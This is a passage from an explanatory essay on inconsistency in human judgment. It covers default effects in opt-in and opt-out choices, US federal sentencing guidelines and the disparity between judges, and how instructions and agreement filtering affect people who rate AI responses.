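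Goldin and Reck's method estimates what these consistent choosers want, even when each person sees only one version. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If nobody deliberately goes against the default, the 40% would allow it under both policies and the 35% who opted out would refuse under both. The remaining 25% follow the default. In general, if p₀ is the share who choose an option when the presentation discourages it and p₁ the share when the presentation encourages it,

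share of consistent choosers who want the option = p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

Here this is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 53%.

The calculation also assumes that the two groups of customers are comparable, that the default doesn't change what people want, and that consistent choosers want what they choose. The last assumption fails if another bias leads people to make the same mistake under both policies.

The result does not cover the 25% who follow the default. Depending on what they want, between 40% and 65% of all customers could be in favour. The share is 53% if they have the same preferences as everyone else, but another of Goldin and Reck's invented examples shows how misleading that assumption can be. Suppose the company makes the choice easier, and now 45% allow the use of their data when they have to opt in and 50% when they have to opt out. Only 5% still follow the default. Of the 20% who have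 become consistent, a quarter want to allow the use of their data. The share of all customers in favour is therefore between 45% and 50%, which is not a majority.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Under the old policy, 49.1% of new employees enrolled, compared with 85.9% under the new one. About 63% would therefore have made the same choice under both policies, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what the researchers assume about the rest:

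| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49% to 86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because the choice matters less to them | 56% | 69% |

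The second row is probably wrong, because groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who wanted to enrol. The last two rows both suggest that most employees wanted a pension, which neither enrolment rate could show by itself.

The method is less suitable when the wording changes the question. In Rugg's experiment, 54% would forbid speeches against democracy and 25% would allow them. The formula puts 68% of consistent people (54 / 79) against the speeches and sets aside the other 21% as people swayed by the verb. But if they think the government should neither ban the speeches nor approve them, they have a settled view, and leaving them out makes the public look more divided than it is.

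Leaving people out is easier to justify when they have no opinion. Goldin and Reck accept that if inconsistent choosers have no preference that ought to count, the analysis can end with the share of consistent choosers who prefer each option. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether inconsistent choosers have such a preference. Asking some of them a follow-up question would provide better evidence than another formula.

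### Sentencing by a grid

Rules reduce inconsistency by limiting what people can decide. From November 1987, federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines built around a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offence on one side and the offender's criminal record on the other. The longest sentence in each box was 25% above the shortest, and judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

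Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases, two judges in the same building should see similar offenders. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used this to compare judges' average sentences. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The percentage fell proportionally more than the number of months because sentences became longer, with the figures implying a rise in the average from about 29 months to 35.

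Apart from the guidelines, the high minimum sentences that Congress introduced for many crimes from the mid-1980s would also have reduced the differences.

Judges' average sentences capture only differences in overall severity, which explained about a tenth of the variation in rank in the 1974 experiment. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*. They found that disparity between judges fell modestly overall, but not for some types of case, and regional differences in drug trafficking sentences seem to have grown.

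They also criticise an earlier evaluation by the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress. The office reported that sentences had become significantly less varied in 57 of 58 groups of similar offenders. But it had used the new guidelines to decide which offenders from the earlier period were similar. Judges in that period had given different weight to facts such as the amount of drugs, so they gave different sentences to offenders whom the guidelines later grouped together. Almost any rule will appear to improve consistency if its own categories are used to decide which cases are alike.

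More uniform prison sentences may not be fairer. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the sentencing guidelines may have produced "unwarranted uniformity", in which judges give the same sentence to people who deserve different ones. They also don't count the difference in punishment between crack and powder cocaine as disparity, because it depends on the drug and not on the judge. If that difference is unjust, every judge who follows the rule will repeat the injustice.

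Rules can also move inconsistency somewhere harder to see. For the same offender, one prosecutor may choose a charge with a ten-year minimum while another chooses one that leads to five years. As a senior Justice Department official, Stephen Trott urged the commission that wrote the guidelines to limit judges' discretion. After experience with the guidelines as a judge, he concluded that "the cure is worse than the disease".

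A rule can be consistent and still conflict with most people's judgments. In *Inconsistency in moral judgements* (Luptáková, 2025), a representative sample of 389 people in the UK decided which of two groups of patients to treat. Common principles for health spending favour the more severely ill when the groups are the same size, and allow enough very small benefits to outweigh one very large benefit. Forty-four percent of people did not always favour the more severely ill. Most of those who did rejected the idea that small benefits can add up without limit. A health service that applied both principles to every case would be predictable, but it would follow a view that few of these people expressed.

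### Instructions, training and agreement

Instructions for people who rate AI responses work much like sentencing guidelines. They help most when raters would otherwise interpret the same question differently without realising it. For example, if the instructions define "helpful", raters can all judge the same kind of help.

The people who rated the similarity of AI responses had detailed definitions and were fairly consistent, but they all had the same instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the definitions helped. A better test would randomly assign raters to three groups. One would get the definitions, another would be trained with feedback on practice items, and the third would get only the question. Each group would then rate some items twice.

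Training can also teach people to reproduce the trainer's opinion. If a developer told raters to mark every request that mentions a weapon as harmful, the raters would agree closely with each other, but they would also mark a historian's question about muskets as harmful. To catch this, the developer can ask raters whether they personally agree with the ratings that the instructions require. If they don't, the instructions have replaced their judgment instead of clarifying it.

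Another approach is to train only on the examples that people agree about. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated figure that learned to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of clips and chose the one that showed the task better. The researchers trained the figure on the majority's choices. Using only the pairs with high agreement brought no meaningful improvement.

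One likely reason is that a majority of 50 already removes most of the random error. Another is that people agree most when one clip is obviously better, and the figure learns little from such pairs once it has the basics. The rest of the experiment fits the second explanation. After the first round of comparisons, when most of the movements still looked random, people's choices trained the figure better than labels computed from the task's programmed score. As the figure improved and the clips became harder to tell apart, the computed labels worked better.

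The result may not carry over to chatbots, where no programmed score defines success and people can disagree because their values differ. Filtering by agreement could do more harm there. If 60% of raters think a chatbot should discuss assisted dying and 40% think it shouldn't, the filter will discard the question, and how the chatbot handles the topic will depend on what it learned from easier questions.
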